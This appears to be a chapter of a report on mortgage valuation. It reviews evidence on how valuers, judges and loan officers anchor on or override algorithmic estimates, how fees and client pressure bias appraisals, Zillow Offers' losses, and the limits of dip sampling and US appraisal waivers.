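The figure for purchases overstates anchoring, because an agreed price is good evidence of what a home is worth. The refinancing figure is harder to excuse, because a refinancing has no agreed price. Even so, Krivorotov and Lacour-Little found that appraisals and AVMs were about equally good at ranking refinanced loans by risk. The appraisers' bias weakened the ranking about as much as the models' random errors did.

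The most direct test of valuers working with a model's estimate comes from Vienna. In *Evaluating human–machine collaboration through a comparative analysis*, Kmen, Navratil and colleagues (2026) asked seven appraisers and six estate agents from one company to estimate the price per square metre of new or refurbished flats sold in late 2023. The model was trained on 21,736 sales between 2018 and 2022. The experts valued five flats using their usual methods, but without access to databases that would have given them the price. Their average error was 11.7%, compared with 9.1% for the model.

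For five other flats, the experts also received the model's estimate and a warning that its average error could be about 15% either way. In ten of the 65 valuations, the expert's figure differed from the estimate by more than 15%. Eight of those ten changes made the result worse.

Two of the model's five estimates were badly wrong. Its estimate for one flat was off by more than 21%. No expert's valuation differed from that estimate by more than 15%, so most were about 20% too low. The model's estimate for another flat was off by 31.5%, and two junior experts came very close to the price by disagreeing with it. Those were the only two large, useful corrections in 26 opportunities. On the other three flats, the model's average error was 5.4% and the experts' was 9.6%, so the experts would have done much better to copy the model. One junior expert's valuation was 72% too high on a flat where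 the model's error was under 5%.

Kmen and colleagues' results give mixed support to their claim that combining expert and model is the most accurate method. The experts beat the model in 55% of valuations when they could see its estimate and in 46% when they couldn't. Counting wins gives a small improvement the same weight as a 72% error. The two percentages also come from different flats, and the sample was small, with few flats and only 13 people.

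The researchers also told the experts that the estimate came from a human expert, to avoid prejudice for or against software. The results therefore show how these experts treated what they thought was a colleague's estimate. If they had known it came from a model, they might have checked it more carefully or dismissed it more readily.

Müller and Lausberg (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in real estate valuation*, did let people use an AI tool openly. They asked 28 participants to value a flat with either that tool or an Excel-based one. The AI tool saved time and brought the valuations closer together but had little effect on their accuracy. Valuers who rely on the same tool can agree because they share its errors, so a manager who checks quality by comparing valuers with each other would see an improvement even if accuracy had not changed.

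### Officials who can overrule a score

Public agencies have used scoring tools on a larger scale, though it is not always clear who was right. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how Polish job centres put every unemployed person into one of three profiles after a computer-based interview. The profile determined what help the person could get. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The government decided to scrap the system.

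Such complaints don't establish that staff corrected the profiles, since a clerk can think a system useless and still leave its answer unchanged. There is also no obvious way to tell whether the corrections they did make were right, because someone who received little help and stayed unemployed might have stayed unemployed with more help too.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided much better evidence. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016 a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. If it rated the risk of a child's removal from home at 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some of the tool's inputs had been incorrect, often because database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores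 and compared the staff's decisions with both the original and the corrected scores.

Staff clearly used the tool but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls in the highest risk category. They declined to investigate in 34% of the cases where the tool recommended it, and in 43% of those where it did so only because of the fault.

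They were better still at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The results support their judgement, as social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Staff heard the call and could look up the correct records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the tool gave them only a number, so they had to consult the records to learn more. These explanations are plausible, but the county did not vary any of these conditions, so the data can't show which of them mattered. It is also unclear whether staff who started after the tool's introduction would do as well.

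Bail judges did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city on the US east coast. The judges' legal task was to release most defendants while minimising the number who missed court or were arrested for a new crime. They overrode an algorithm's recommendations in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

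Angelova and colleagues asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Matching the release rates made the comparison fair, because a judge who releases more people will see more of them reoffend. The comparison also required an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate the risk posed by those whom strict judges detained.

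On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by tossing a coin. On average, the overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The equivalent for a valuer would be to mark down every flat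 in a district after one loan there defaulted.

These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which makes them more like desk reviewers than valuers who inspect the property. The report contained facts that the algorithm had not used, but most judges seem to have been unable to tell which of those facts mattered.

Experts may also accept a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with believing it. In Kentucky, bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Albright found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation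 attracts less blame if the defendant reoffends. A valuer who signs an output without reading it gets little legal protection from it, but may still feel safer agreeing with the software than disagreeing with it.

### Loan officers and bankers

Lending decisions are closer to mortgage valuation, and the lender eventually finds out which loans went bad. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had 6.8% fewer defaults. People and machines performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, so most of the machine's advantage must have come from riskier or more complex loans, which firms usually reserve for human judgement. But the experiment compared the algorithm with people working alone, and people who can see a machine's recommendation might do better.

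*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a financial technology company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers made the final decision after receiving an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database, such as an impression of how the owner runs the business. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

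Experiments with bankers have also given more encouraging results than the bail study. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank, which gave a banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice. The results did not support the fear that bankers would override the AI inefficiently. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University discusses another field experiment, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

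The hotline staff and these loan officers had useful information that the software lacked. Most of the bail judges had extra information too, so having it is not enough to make an override right. For valuers, the most promising overrides are probably those based on a specific fact with a known effect on price, such as a missing bedroom or a short lease, rather than on a general feeling that the figure is too high.

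### Remedies

Valuers can avoid anchoring by estimating the value before they see the model's output, which keeps the two opinions separate. Suppose the model's typical error is 8% and the valuer's is 10%. If their errors are unrelated, an average that gives the model about 61% of the weight has a typical error of 6.2%. But if the valuer sees the output first, their errors will become more alike. Once the correlation reaches 0.8, even the best weighted average has a typical error of 8%, the same as the model alone.

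Experimental evidence supports combining separate judgements. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a method that weights each judgement by the confidence behind it. Adding a person to a machine-only team improved its performance at recognising distorted images. People are less good at combining judgements in their heads. Kmen and colleagues summarise a 2023 experiment with 227 radiologists in which the AI was more accurate than most of them. Seeing its predictions did not always improve their diagnoses, because they adjusted their beliefs wrongly.

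A valuer can't simply report a weighted average of the two figures, because professional standards require judgement. But a large gap between them is a good reason to look again. If the errors were the size given above and uncorrelated, the figures would differ by more than 25% for about one home in twenty.

The drawback is the cost of the unaided first estimate. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses data from an experiment in which people priced 12 houses unaided and then revised their estimates with AI help. It doesn't count this cost when comparing policies, because every policy it considers already has the unaided estimates. A valuation firm has to pay for them, and they take up much of the time the AVM was meant to save. Asking for an unaided estimate on a random tenth of files would be cheaper, but it would protect only those files from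 anchoring.

Showing people how uncertain a model is seems to reduce distrust more than it reduces blind acceptance. In an experiment that Kmen and colleagues describe, 190 people predicted rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the help of a model, and they generally disagreed with it less when they could see its uncertainty. That is useful if people are rejecting good advice, but a lender worried about overvaluation wants them to disagree more with the bad outputs in particular. The 15% warning in Vienna didn't achieve this either. It was an average for the whole model, so it didn't show the experts which two estimates were bad. A confidence score for each home would be more informative, though it can't reflect problems that are missing from the data.

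Showing how the model works does not necessarily help either. Kmen and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which 3,800 people predicted New York flat prices with a model's help. Participants who could see the model's workings did not follow it more closely, and they were worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Most were not property experts, and a valuer might cope better. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that displaying the Allegheny tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records. A sensible compromise would be to show valuers the few inputs they can check, such as floor area and number of bedrooms, next to an independent source for each.

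Planting known errors is the most direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate, and the Allegheny fault was in effect an accidental test of this kind. A firm could raise the floor area in some files by 15 square metres, count how many the reviewer catches, and restore the right figures before anyone lends on them. The test needs a fair number of files, because if a reviewer catches six out of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The firm must also count how many good outputs the reviewer rejects, or it will reward people for rejecting everything. A reviewer's catch rate for false floor areas may also be a poor guide to whether they would notice damp.

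Valuation regulators have chosen to require reasons as the remedy, but the evidence on accountability is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that making people answerable for their decisions reduced automation bias. But *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about one detained unnecessarily, so scrutiny pushed the judges towards the decision that was easiest to defend.

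Requiring written reasons could have the same effect on valuers if one answer takes more writing than the other, as rejection does under the RICS standard. The Dutch rule is more balanced because it requires an explanation either way. Lu's experiment suggests that the wording of the request matters too. Asking "What would make this figure wrong?" prompts more criticism than asking "Why are you overriding it?"

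Training might help some reviewers. Software that helped valuers recognise possible anchors reduced anchoring in a mock valuation of a small office building. In an experiment with students, Palm and Bengtsson found that those with an engineering education were less vulnerable to anchoring. They attribute this to the emphasis engineering courses place on thinking in models, although students who choose engineering may already differ from others. Angelova and colleagues propose teaching judges to focus on the factors that their best colleagues use and, if training fails, limiting the discretion of the least skilled. A valuation firm could similarly let some reviewers replace figures and others only reject them, provided it knows which reviewers are skilled.

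### How far this applies to valuers

The Allegheny result probably carries over to errors in a model's inputs if the valuer can check them against another source, such as the house itself during an inspection. A desk reviewer who sees only the supplier's report is in a weaker position than the hotline staff, who had both the call and the original records. The bail results are a warning about overrides based on general impressions, but the 90% figure should not be applied to valuers, because judges were predicting human behaviour and most valuers have specific training in what they are predicting.

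Anchoring almost certainly carries over to valuers who use AVMs, since it has appeared in experiments with estate agents and in the work of licensed appraisers. The size of the effect is less certain, because valuers know that an AVM can be wrong, whereas the Viennese experts thought they were looking at a colleague's estimate.

The older studies also involved simple tools. The bail algorithm added up points for a short list of factors, while a current AVM can use hundreds of characteristics and sometimes photographs. A reviewer can now add less from the records alone, so the case for overriding depends more on what someone learns at the property.

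Measuring valuers' overrides properly would face the same difficulty as the bail study. The lender can check a rejected output against the full valuation that follows, but often has nothing to compare an approved one with, particularly for a remortgage, which involves no sale. The lender could order full valuations on a random sample of approved outputs, from valuers who have not seen the model's figure. In the example at the start of this section, the first reviewer approved 966 outputs, of which 35 were bad, so a sample of 100 would contain about four bad ones. At 600 euros each, those 100 valuations would cost more than the lender had paid for all 1,000 reviews.

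## Time, fees and client pressure on the decision to override

A valuer who finds a problem with a model output still has to decide whether to override it. An override takes time that the fee may not cover, can bring questions from the lender, and may lose the valuer future work. A valuer can therefore be good at spotting bad outputs and still accept many of them.

### Fees and deadlines

*Relational Contracts, Reputational Concerns, and Appraiser Behavior* (Agarwal, Song and Yao, 2017) explains that American appraisers earn a fixed fee whatever the quality of their work, so they have a strong incentive to complete more jobs. In an invented example, a desk reviewer earns 30 per file and needs 10 minutes to approve an output, but 45 to reject one and explain why. In the extra 35 minutes, the reviewer could have approved three and a half more files and earned 105. A reviewer who rejects a valuation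 of 300,000 because they think the home is worth only 280,000 therefore gives up 105 in fees.

A higher fee for every file would not solve this. If the firm doubled the fee to 60, a rejection would cost the reviewer 210 in lost fees, though a better-paid reviewer might feel less need to hurry. To make the two choices equally attractive, the firm would have to pay by the hour or pay more for a rejection (135 in the original example). A salaried employee with a daily target for completed files faces a similar problem.

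Deadlines add to the pressure because lenders compete on speed, and a few days can matter. In October 2026 the president of a mortgage brokers' association told Sexton that he expected a new format for American appraisal reports to add three to five days (*Appraisal changes raise key questions for brokers, NAMB president says*, 2026). He had received quotes of $850 for a report in the new format and $555 for one in the old, and thought some lenders would keep the old format as long as they could because it was cheaper and faster. Estate agents were writing purchase contracts with 30 days to complete. An override that requires a new inspection could easily add as many days as the new format.

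A US executive order of March 2026 asked agencies to set "clear appraisal timelines" and cut costs, Kim Perotti wrote in the trade publication Appraisal Buzz. Perotti, who co-founded a company that manages appraisals for lenders, expected lenders to press harder on price and speed wherever the rules allow an alternative to a traditional appraisal.

### Which choice takes more paperwork

Professional rules could counter these incentives by making acceptance at least as much work as rejection. The three sets of rules described earlier differ in how far they do so:

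| Rules | To accept an output | To reject an output | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICS | A written reliability decision, or none for most files if the firm uses dip samples | A written decision, plus a letter giving the client the reasons | Accepting |
| USPAP (United States) | Evidence in the workfile that the output is credible | Evidence in the workfile for another figure | Depends on what other evidence the appraiser already has |
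| NRVT (Netherlands) | An explanation in the valuer's own words | An explanation in the valuer's own words | About equal for the valuer, but accepting is much cheaper for the borrower |

The RICS rules favour acceptance most in high-volume work. If a firm checks a random 5% of 1,000 outputs, it can accept the other 950 without an individual written decision, but it still has to write to the client about any output it finds unusable. RICS could reduce the imbalance by letting firms report rejections to a lender in a monthly list, with a line of reasons for each.

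Under USPAP, an appraiser who has already inspected the home and analysed comparable sales needs little extra work to reject a model's figure. Checking the figure before accepting it is also quick, according to Traut's *AI Usage in Appraisals*, which says that spot-checking an AI tool's calculations takes minutes, not hours. Traut develops courses for a training company and has some reason to make the task sound manageable. But she also says that appraisers who can't support a tool's conclusion independently shouldn't use it. Accepting an output therefore saves much time only for appraisers who ignore that advice, and they may be unable to support the value if an investigator asks for the workfile.

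The Dutch rules come closest to making the valuer's paperwork neutral between accepting and rejecting an output, but it also matters who does the full valuation that follows a rejection. Reviewers who could do it themselves would have a reason to reject too many outputs, since the second fee is much larger. If the job always goes to someone else, the reviewer gets no second fee and may annoy the lender by rejecting. Giving the job to someone else seems to protect borrowers better from unnecessary fees, but only if the reviewer is paid enough for a rejection to cover the time it takes.

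### Collateral Underwriter

American appraisers also have software checking their work. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, introduced Collateral Underwriter in January 2015. According to Appraisal Buzz, the program gives the lender a risk score for each appraisal, from 1 (lowest risk) to 5, along with flags and messages. It suggests alternative comparable sales and compares the appraiser's adjustments with those other appraisers made in the same area.

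Lenders have money at stake in an appraisal's risk score. A lender that sells a mortgage normally promises that the home's value is sound, and may have to buy the loan back if it isn't. A low enough score can release the lender from that promise. Sexton reports that from March 2027, loans with old-format appraisals will lose this protection, and the review tools will stop returning standard risk scores for them.

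Suppose an appraiser deducts 20,000 for a failing roof in an area where others usually deduct 8,000 for a poor one. The deduction may be correct, because the appraiser has seen the roof, but it looks unusual and the appraiser may have to defend it in writing. Just before Fannie Mae launched its appraisal software, Inside Mortgage Finance's *Will Fannie's New Appraisal App Raise Costs, Bog Down Closings?* (2015) reported fears that lenders would send appraisals back and that the software would present up to 20 comparable sales for appraisers to dispute. These were predictions, partly from an anonymous mortgage specialist, and don't show how much extra work followed.

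The software should also discourage inflated values. Fannie Mae says that its flags cover the risk of overvaluation, and it hoped to add a message about undervaluation in 2022. An appraiser under pressure to reach a high figure can point out that the lender's checks may flag it. The comparison with other appraisers is less helpful here, because a careful appraiser will be an outlier if most others in the area make generous adjustments.

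### Valuations that match the purchase price

Clients pressured valuers long before AVMs became common, and the best evidence of the effects comes from full valuations. In *De kwaliteit en onafhankelijkheid van woningtaxaties* (2019), van der Molen and Nijskens of the Dutch central bank compared 216,000 valuations from 2012 to 2017 with the prices buyers had agreed to pay. A third of the valuations equalled the price to the euro, almost 60% were higher and fewer than 8% were lower. The higher valuations exceeded the price by an average of 5.3% and a median of 2.3%.

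Unbiased valuations should be close to the agreed price, but they would fall below it about as often as above it and would rarely match it exactly. Dutch valuers usually know the price before they start. A rising market doesn't explain the pattern, because valuers work from sales that are a few months old. When prices were rising quickly in 2016 and 2017, their figures should have tended to be too low.

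The sample contained only purchases that went ahead, so it may have missed some low valuations, but lenders and estate agents told the researchers that low valuations seldom ended a purchase. Van der Molen and Nijskens suggest that one reason may be that valuers who say in advance that the price looks too high don't get the job. If so, some of the most effective pressure comes before a valuer is hired and isn't recorded in the valuer's file.

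The high valuations let people borrow more. About 14% of the loans would have broken the legal limit on the loan-to-value ratio if banks had used the purchase price instead of the valuation. The median difference between the two figures in these cases was about 10,000 euros. In June 2025, the Dutch finance minister told parliament about a new evaluation of the lending rules. According to Minister van Financiën's *Integrale visie op de woningmarkt* (2025), it was still too easy to get a valuation at or above the price, mainly because valuers felt pressure to let purchases go through.

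*Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) compares valuations by American appraisers who knew the contract price with valuations by those who didn't, using 8,533 homes that Fannie Mae had taken over after borrowers defaulted. One appraiser valued each home before it had a buyer, and another valued it within six months for the buyer's mortgage, knowing the contract price. Nobody altered the homes in between. The first valuation exactly matched the eventual contract price in 3.0% of cases, and the second in 19.2%. After allowing for changes in local prices, the second valuations were 4.2% higher on average. In the published version, Eriksen and colleagues put the difference between 4.2% and 8.3%.

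Knowing the contract price brought individual valuations closer to it. The share of valuations within 10% of the price was 61% in the first group and 84% in the second. But the first valuations averaged 1.0% below the price and the second averaged 4.0% above it, so the second appraisers did more than adjust their estimates toward the price. The two groups also worked for different clients, the first for a company that wanted to market a home and the second for a lender considering a loan. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of knowing the price from the effect of the client's interest in it.

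In *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, the same team, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, examined 6.5 million appraisals from 2013 to 2017 to find where the upward bias enters. After appraisers adjust the prices of their comparable sales, they decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose three adjusted prices are 280,000, 290,000 and 300,000, and the contract price is 297,000. A simple average gives 290,000, but weights of 5%, 20% and 75% give exactly 297,000.

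Appraisers often had good reasons to weight comparable sales unequally, such as one sale being much closer to the home, but their weighting tended to support the contract price. When the simple average was below that price, they weighted the sales so that the valuation reached it in 69% of cases. When the average was high enough, they used the weights to go below the price in fewer than 0.5% of cases. They were about two percentage points more likely to raise a low average to the contract price for the lender they worked with most. This small difference suggests that appraisers' habit of confirming the price goes well beyond favours for regular clients.

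Regular clients can still penalise appraisers for low valuations by sending them less work. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3.7 million American appraisals from 2012 to 2015. Of these, 31% exactly equalled the contract price and only 7.5% were below it. One extra appraisal below the price reduced an appraiser's later business from the same lender by 3.7%. Lenders sent as much work to appraisers who matched the price as to those who exceeded it, but less to those who exceeded it by more than 15%. The safest figure for an appraiser who wanted more work was therefore the contract price or a little above. Appraisers who did most of their work for one lender matched the price 25.5% more often for that lender than other appraisers did, and 18.9% less often for their remaining clients.

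### A model output as a second opinion

Agarwal and colleagues found that automated valuations of the same homes were spread roughly evenly above and below the contract price. A model's output could therefore help a valuer resist a client's preferred figure, though it could also anchor the valuer's own estimate.

Suppose the buyer has agreed to pay 310,000 and the valuer's comparable sales support 290,000. If an AVM gives 291,000, the valuer can defend the low valuation more easily by showing the lender a second figure from a source with no interest in the purchase. If the AVM gives 312,000, the valuer has to reject both the agreed price and the AVM's figure, and will find it harder to keep to 290,000 even if the AVM's figure doesn't reflect a serious defect.

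In Eriksen and colleagues' larger study, about 80% of appraisals reached the contract price even when the AVM's estimate was more than 10% below it. Some of those appraisers will have been right, because they had seen features that the model missed. The researchers used the AVM only as a benchmark and did not test what appraisers do when they can see its estimate. Still, a low model value is not enough by itself to stop appraisers from confirming the price.

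A valuer who wants to use the model's output as protection against client pressure should get it before learning the price, and should be wary of outputs that the client supplies. A lender could ask three suppliers for a value and pass on only the highest, so the valuer would again be given a number the client chose. If the model uses the home's current listing, the asking price has already influenced its estimate. A model that excludes the listing would be less accurate on average but a better check on the price.

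### Zillow Offers

The pressure to accept an algorithm's figure can also come from an employer. In 2018 Zillow started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes directly from owners, repaired them and resold them. An algorithm estimated each home's resale price a few months ahead, and the company's pricing staff could adjust the estimate. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial cash offer for some homes.

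Zillow launched Project Ketchup when it was buying fewer homes than it wanted and had fallen behind its rival Opendoor. According to Parker and Putzier's *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2021), managers raised the company's offers to win more sellers and limited the pricing staff's freedom to question the algorithm's figures. A staff member who lowered an offer might have been right about the home, but each lower offer made the purchase target harder to meet.

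In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the stated value of its unsold homes by $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home it owned at the end of September, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. The home-buying division lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

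Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, which he said was far greater than the company had expected. The algorithm did get prices wrong, because the market cooled in the second half of the year after an exceptional rise. Managers also chose to add to the algorithm's offers and to buy homes faster than the company could repair them. Zillow had already stopped signing new purchase contracts in October because of a backlog of renovations. A home that waits longer for repairs sells later, so its sale price is harder to predict.

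Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the same quarter without a comparable write-down, so buying homes with an algorithm did not have to end this way in 2021. Opendoor's result did not prove the method was safe, though, and the company lost $1.4 billion in 2022, when rising interest rates hit the housing market.

A company that makes offers from a model can lose money even if the model is accurate on average. Suppose it offers 300,000 for each of ten homes that look identical in the records. Five are worth 320,000, and the other five are worth 280,000 because of defects that only their owners know about. The average valuation is exactly right, but if only the owners of the defective homes accept, the company loses 20,000 on each purchase. Staff who can inspect a home and lower the offer are one of the few protections against this.

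It is less certain that Zillow's staff, given more discretion, would have prevented most of the loss. The company's filings and the press reports don't compare the prices staff would have set with what the homes sold for. Staff might have caught bad roofs and awkward locations but still missed the slowdown, which would have affected every home at once. The limits on their discretion probably made the losses worse, but the decision to buy so many homes so quickly looks like the larger mistake.

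### What the independence rules leave out

American rules on appraiser independence deal mainly with pressure from people involved in a mortgage. They grew out of a case brought by New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo. He accused a company that managed appraisals for the lender Washington Mutual of making appraisers support inflated prices. In 2009 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which kept lending staff out of ordering appraisals and banned attempts to influence the result. Congress wrote similar protections into law in 2010.

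*The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* reports that the code made inflated valuations less likely and low ones more common, although valuations remained too high on average. The effect seems to have faded, because in Fannie Mae's figures the share of valuations at or above the purchase price fell from 98% in 2007 to 94% in 2009 but had nearly returned to its pre-reform average by 2015. Many lenders now order appraisals through management companies, which partly separate appraisers from loan officers. Agarwal and colleagues found that this made appraisals only about 1% less likely to equal the contract price.

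The effect is small partly because the law still allows people to question a valuation in ways that create work for the appraiser. A loan officer or estate agent may ask the appraiser to consider another comparable sale, explain a conclusion or correct an error. Each request can be sensible, and a ban would leave real mistakes uncorrected. But people have much more reason to make such requests when a valuation is too low for the purchase, and the appraiser usually earns nothing for answering.

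Appraisers still receive the purchase contract, which states the agreed price. Palim and Rosenblatt (2016), in *Opportunities to Improve the Value of Appraisals*, suggested that lenders consider withholding that price. Withholding it would remove some useful evidence, and an appraiser could often guess the price from the listing. As a compromise, lenders could reveal the price only after the appraiser has recorded a first figure, so that any later change is visible and needs a reason.

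European independence rules have had similar trouble. EU mortgage law has required lenders to use an independent valuation since 2016, yet van der Molen and Nijskens saw no sharp fall in valuations that exactly matched the purchase price in 2016 or 2017. A Dutch working group later proposed limiting mortgages to the purchase price. That would remove the benefit of valuing a home above its price, but the housing minister told the Tweede Kamer in 2022 that valuers would still have a reason to reach the price itself.

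None of these rules does much to prevent a fee that makes rejection unprofitable or a target that leaves ten minutes for each file. US law requires lenders to pay appraisers a "customary and reasonable" fee, but this requirement concerns the amount, and in the earlier example a higher fee per file did not remove the incentive to approve. The rules did not cover Zillow's pricing staff, because they worked for the buyer and were not appraising homes for a lender. The federal ban on coercion also excludes estimates produced solely by an automated system from its definition of a valuation. Lenders that want a higher figure from a model have no appraiser to coerce, so other rules have to govern which models they choose and how they use them.

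## Valuations that no licensed person examines

A lender can receive a model output that no valuer has examined. This happens when a firm produces so many outputs that it checks only a sample, and when the law or a mortgage buyer allows a lender to lend without an appraisal. In both cases, an organisation is responsible for how well the process works, but no named person has formed an opinion of the individual home's value.

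### What a dip sample can find

Under the RICS standard on AI, a firm that automates its outputs or produces them in high volume generally doesn't have to scrutinise each one. Pullinger and Rowlands consider such scrutiny neither necessary nor proportionate. The firm must instead check randomised dip samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output, including those nobody checked. The standard sets no sample size, no interval and no error rate at which the firm must stop using the model.

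Some arithmetic helps to fill that gap. If a share p of the outputs is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 2% bad and a sample of 149, that is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%, so the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one bad output. Better models need larger samples:

| Share of outputs that are bad | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
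|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The number of files checked matters here, not the percentage. A firm that checks 5% of its files looks at 500 in a month when it produces 10,000, which is ample, but only ten in a month when it produces 200. If 2% of files are bad, a sample of ten has less than a one-in-five chance of including one.

These figures also assume that the checker recognises every bad output in the sample. The reviewer in an earlier example caught only 30% of them. With that reviewer, a sample of 149 has about a 59% chance of revealing a problem, and the firm would need a sample of about 500 to raise the chance to 95%. Even with a perfect checker, finding no errors in 149 files doesn't rule out an error rate of nearly 2%, which would mean almost 200 bad outputs in a batch of 10,000.

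Correcting the bad valuations found in a sample leaves the unsampled ones uncorrected. If 200 of the 10,000 valuations are bad, a sample of 149 will contain about three. The firm will correct those three, and about 197 will stay in the lender's files. The firm will know that it has a problem, but not which other homes are affected. It will also have only a rough estimate of the error rate, because three bad valuations in 149 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.8%.

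If the firm finds out why an output was wrong, it may be able to find other valuations with the same error. For example, if the supplier's data listed some floor areas in square feet as though they were square metres, the firm can search the whole batch for other cases. It can't do this if the cause was damp that the data doesn't record. The standard leaves the firm to decide on this follow-up and on when to sample. A firm that samples before it releases a batch can hold the batch back, but if it waits until the end of the quarter, the lender may have already paid out the loans.

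Random samples also often miss faults confined to a small group. If a model overvalues loft conversions and there are 50 of them among 10,000 homes, a sample of 149 has a 47% chance of including none. The firm would do better to draw a separate random sample from each type of home it has doubts about.

The type of check affects both the cost and what the check can find. At the Dutch prices used earlier, 149 desk reviews would cost about 8,200 euros but would not reveal a ruined kitchen. Full valuations would, but 149 of them would cost about 89,000 euros, or roughly 9 euros for each of the 10,000 outputs.

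On a plain reading of the rules, checking a sample does not make the other 9,851 outputs valuations. The exception in the AI standard covers only the written decision on each output, not the professional judgement that the Red Book requires. For an unsampled home, the client therefore receives an AVM output for which the firm is accountable. A firm that lets a lender believe this is a valuation is also misleading the lender.

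### American loans without an appraisal

Banks in the United States don't need an appraisal for a home loan of $400,000 or less, a threshold that federal regulators raised from $250,000 in 2019. A lender using the exemption must still get an "evaluation" of the property that is consistent with safe and sound banking, as the three main bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve Board and FDIC) explained when they proposed the change. The person who prepares the evaluation doesn't need an appraiser's licence or have to follow USPAP, and may be a bank employee working largely from an AVM.

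The threshold is based on the size of the loan, which is a poor guide to its risk. A bank can lend $380,000 on a $400,000 home (a loan-to-value ratio of 95%) without an appraisal, but it needs one to lend $450,000 on a $1.5 million home (30%). In the second case, the home would still cover the loan even if the valuation were $1 million too high.

Congress was much stricter about loans with unusually high interest rates. With some exceptions, the lender needs a written appraisal by someone who has been inside the home. Loans of up to $34,200 are exempt, and the limit rises to $35,500 on 1 January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *US Regulators Raise 2027 Appraisal Exemption Threshold for Higher-Priced Mortgages to $35,500* (2026). A high-rate loan of $300,000 can therefore need an appraiser even though an ordinary loan of the same size does not.

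Loans that lenders sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac follow those companies' own requirements, which the companies can waive. The Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) sets out how an appraisal waiver works:

1. The lender submits the loan to the company's automated underwriting system, with the agreed price for a purchase or an estimate of the home's value for a refinancing.
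2. The company runs that figure through its internal models, which may include an AVM.
3. If the figure and the rest of the loan are within the company's risk limits, it offers the lender a waiver.

The company therefore uses its model to check a value that somebody else has supplied. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 310,000 and the model's estimate is 296,000. If the difference is within the company's limits, the loan goes ahead on a value of 310,000. Researchers were suspicious when 7.5% of refinancing appraisals exactly matched the estimate on the application, but with a waiver the value always matches the figure submitted.

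Fannie Mae began replacing the term "appraisal waiver" with "value acceptance" in March 2023, partly because it no longer wanted to imply that an appraisal was the default. The new name describes what happens more accurately, but it also means that a lender that wants an appraiser now appears to be asking for something extra.

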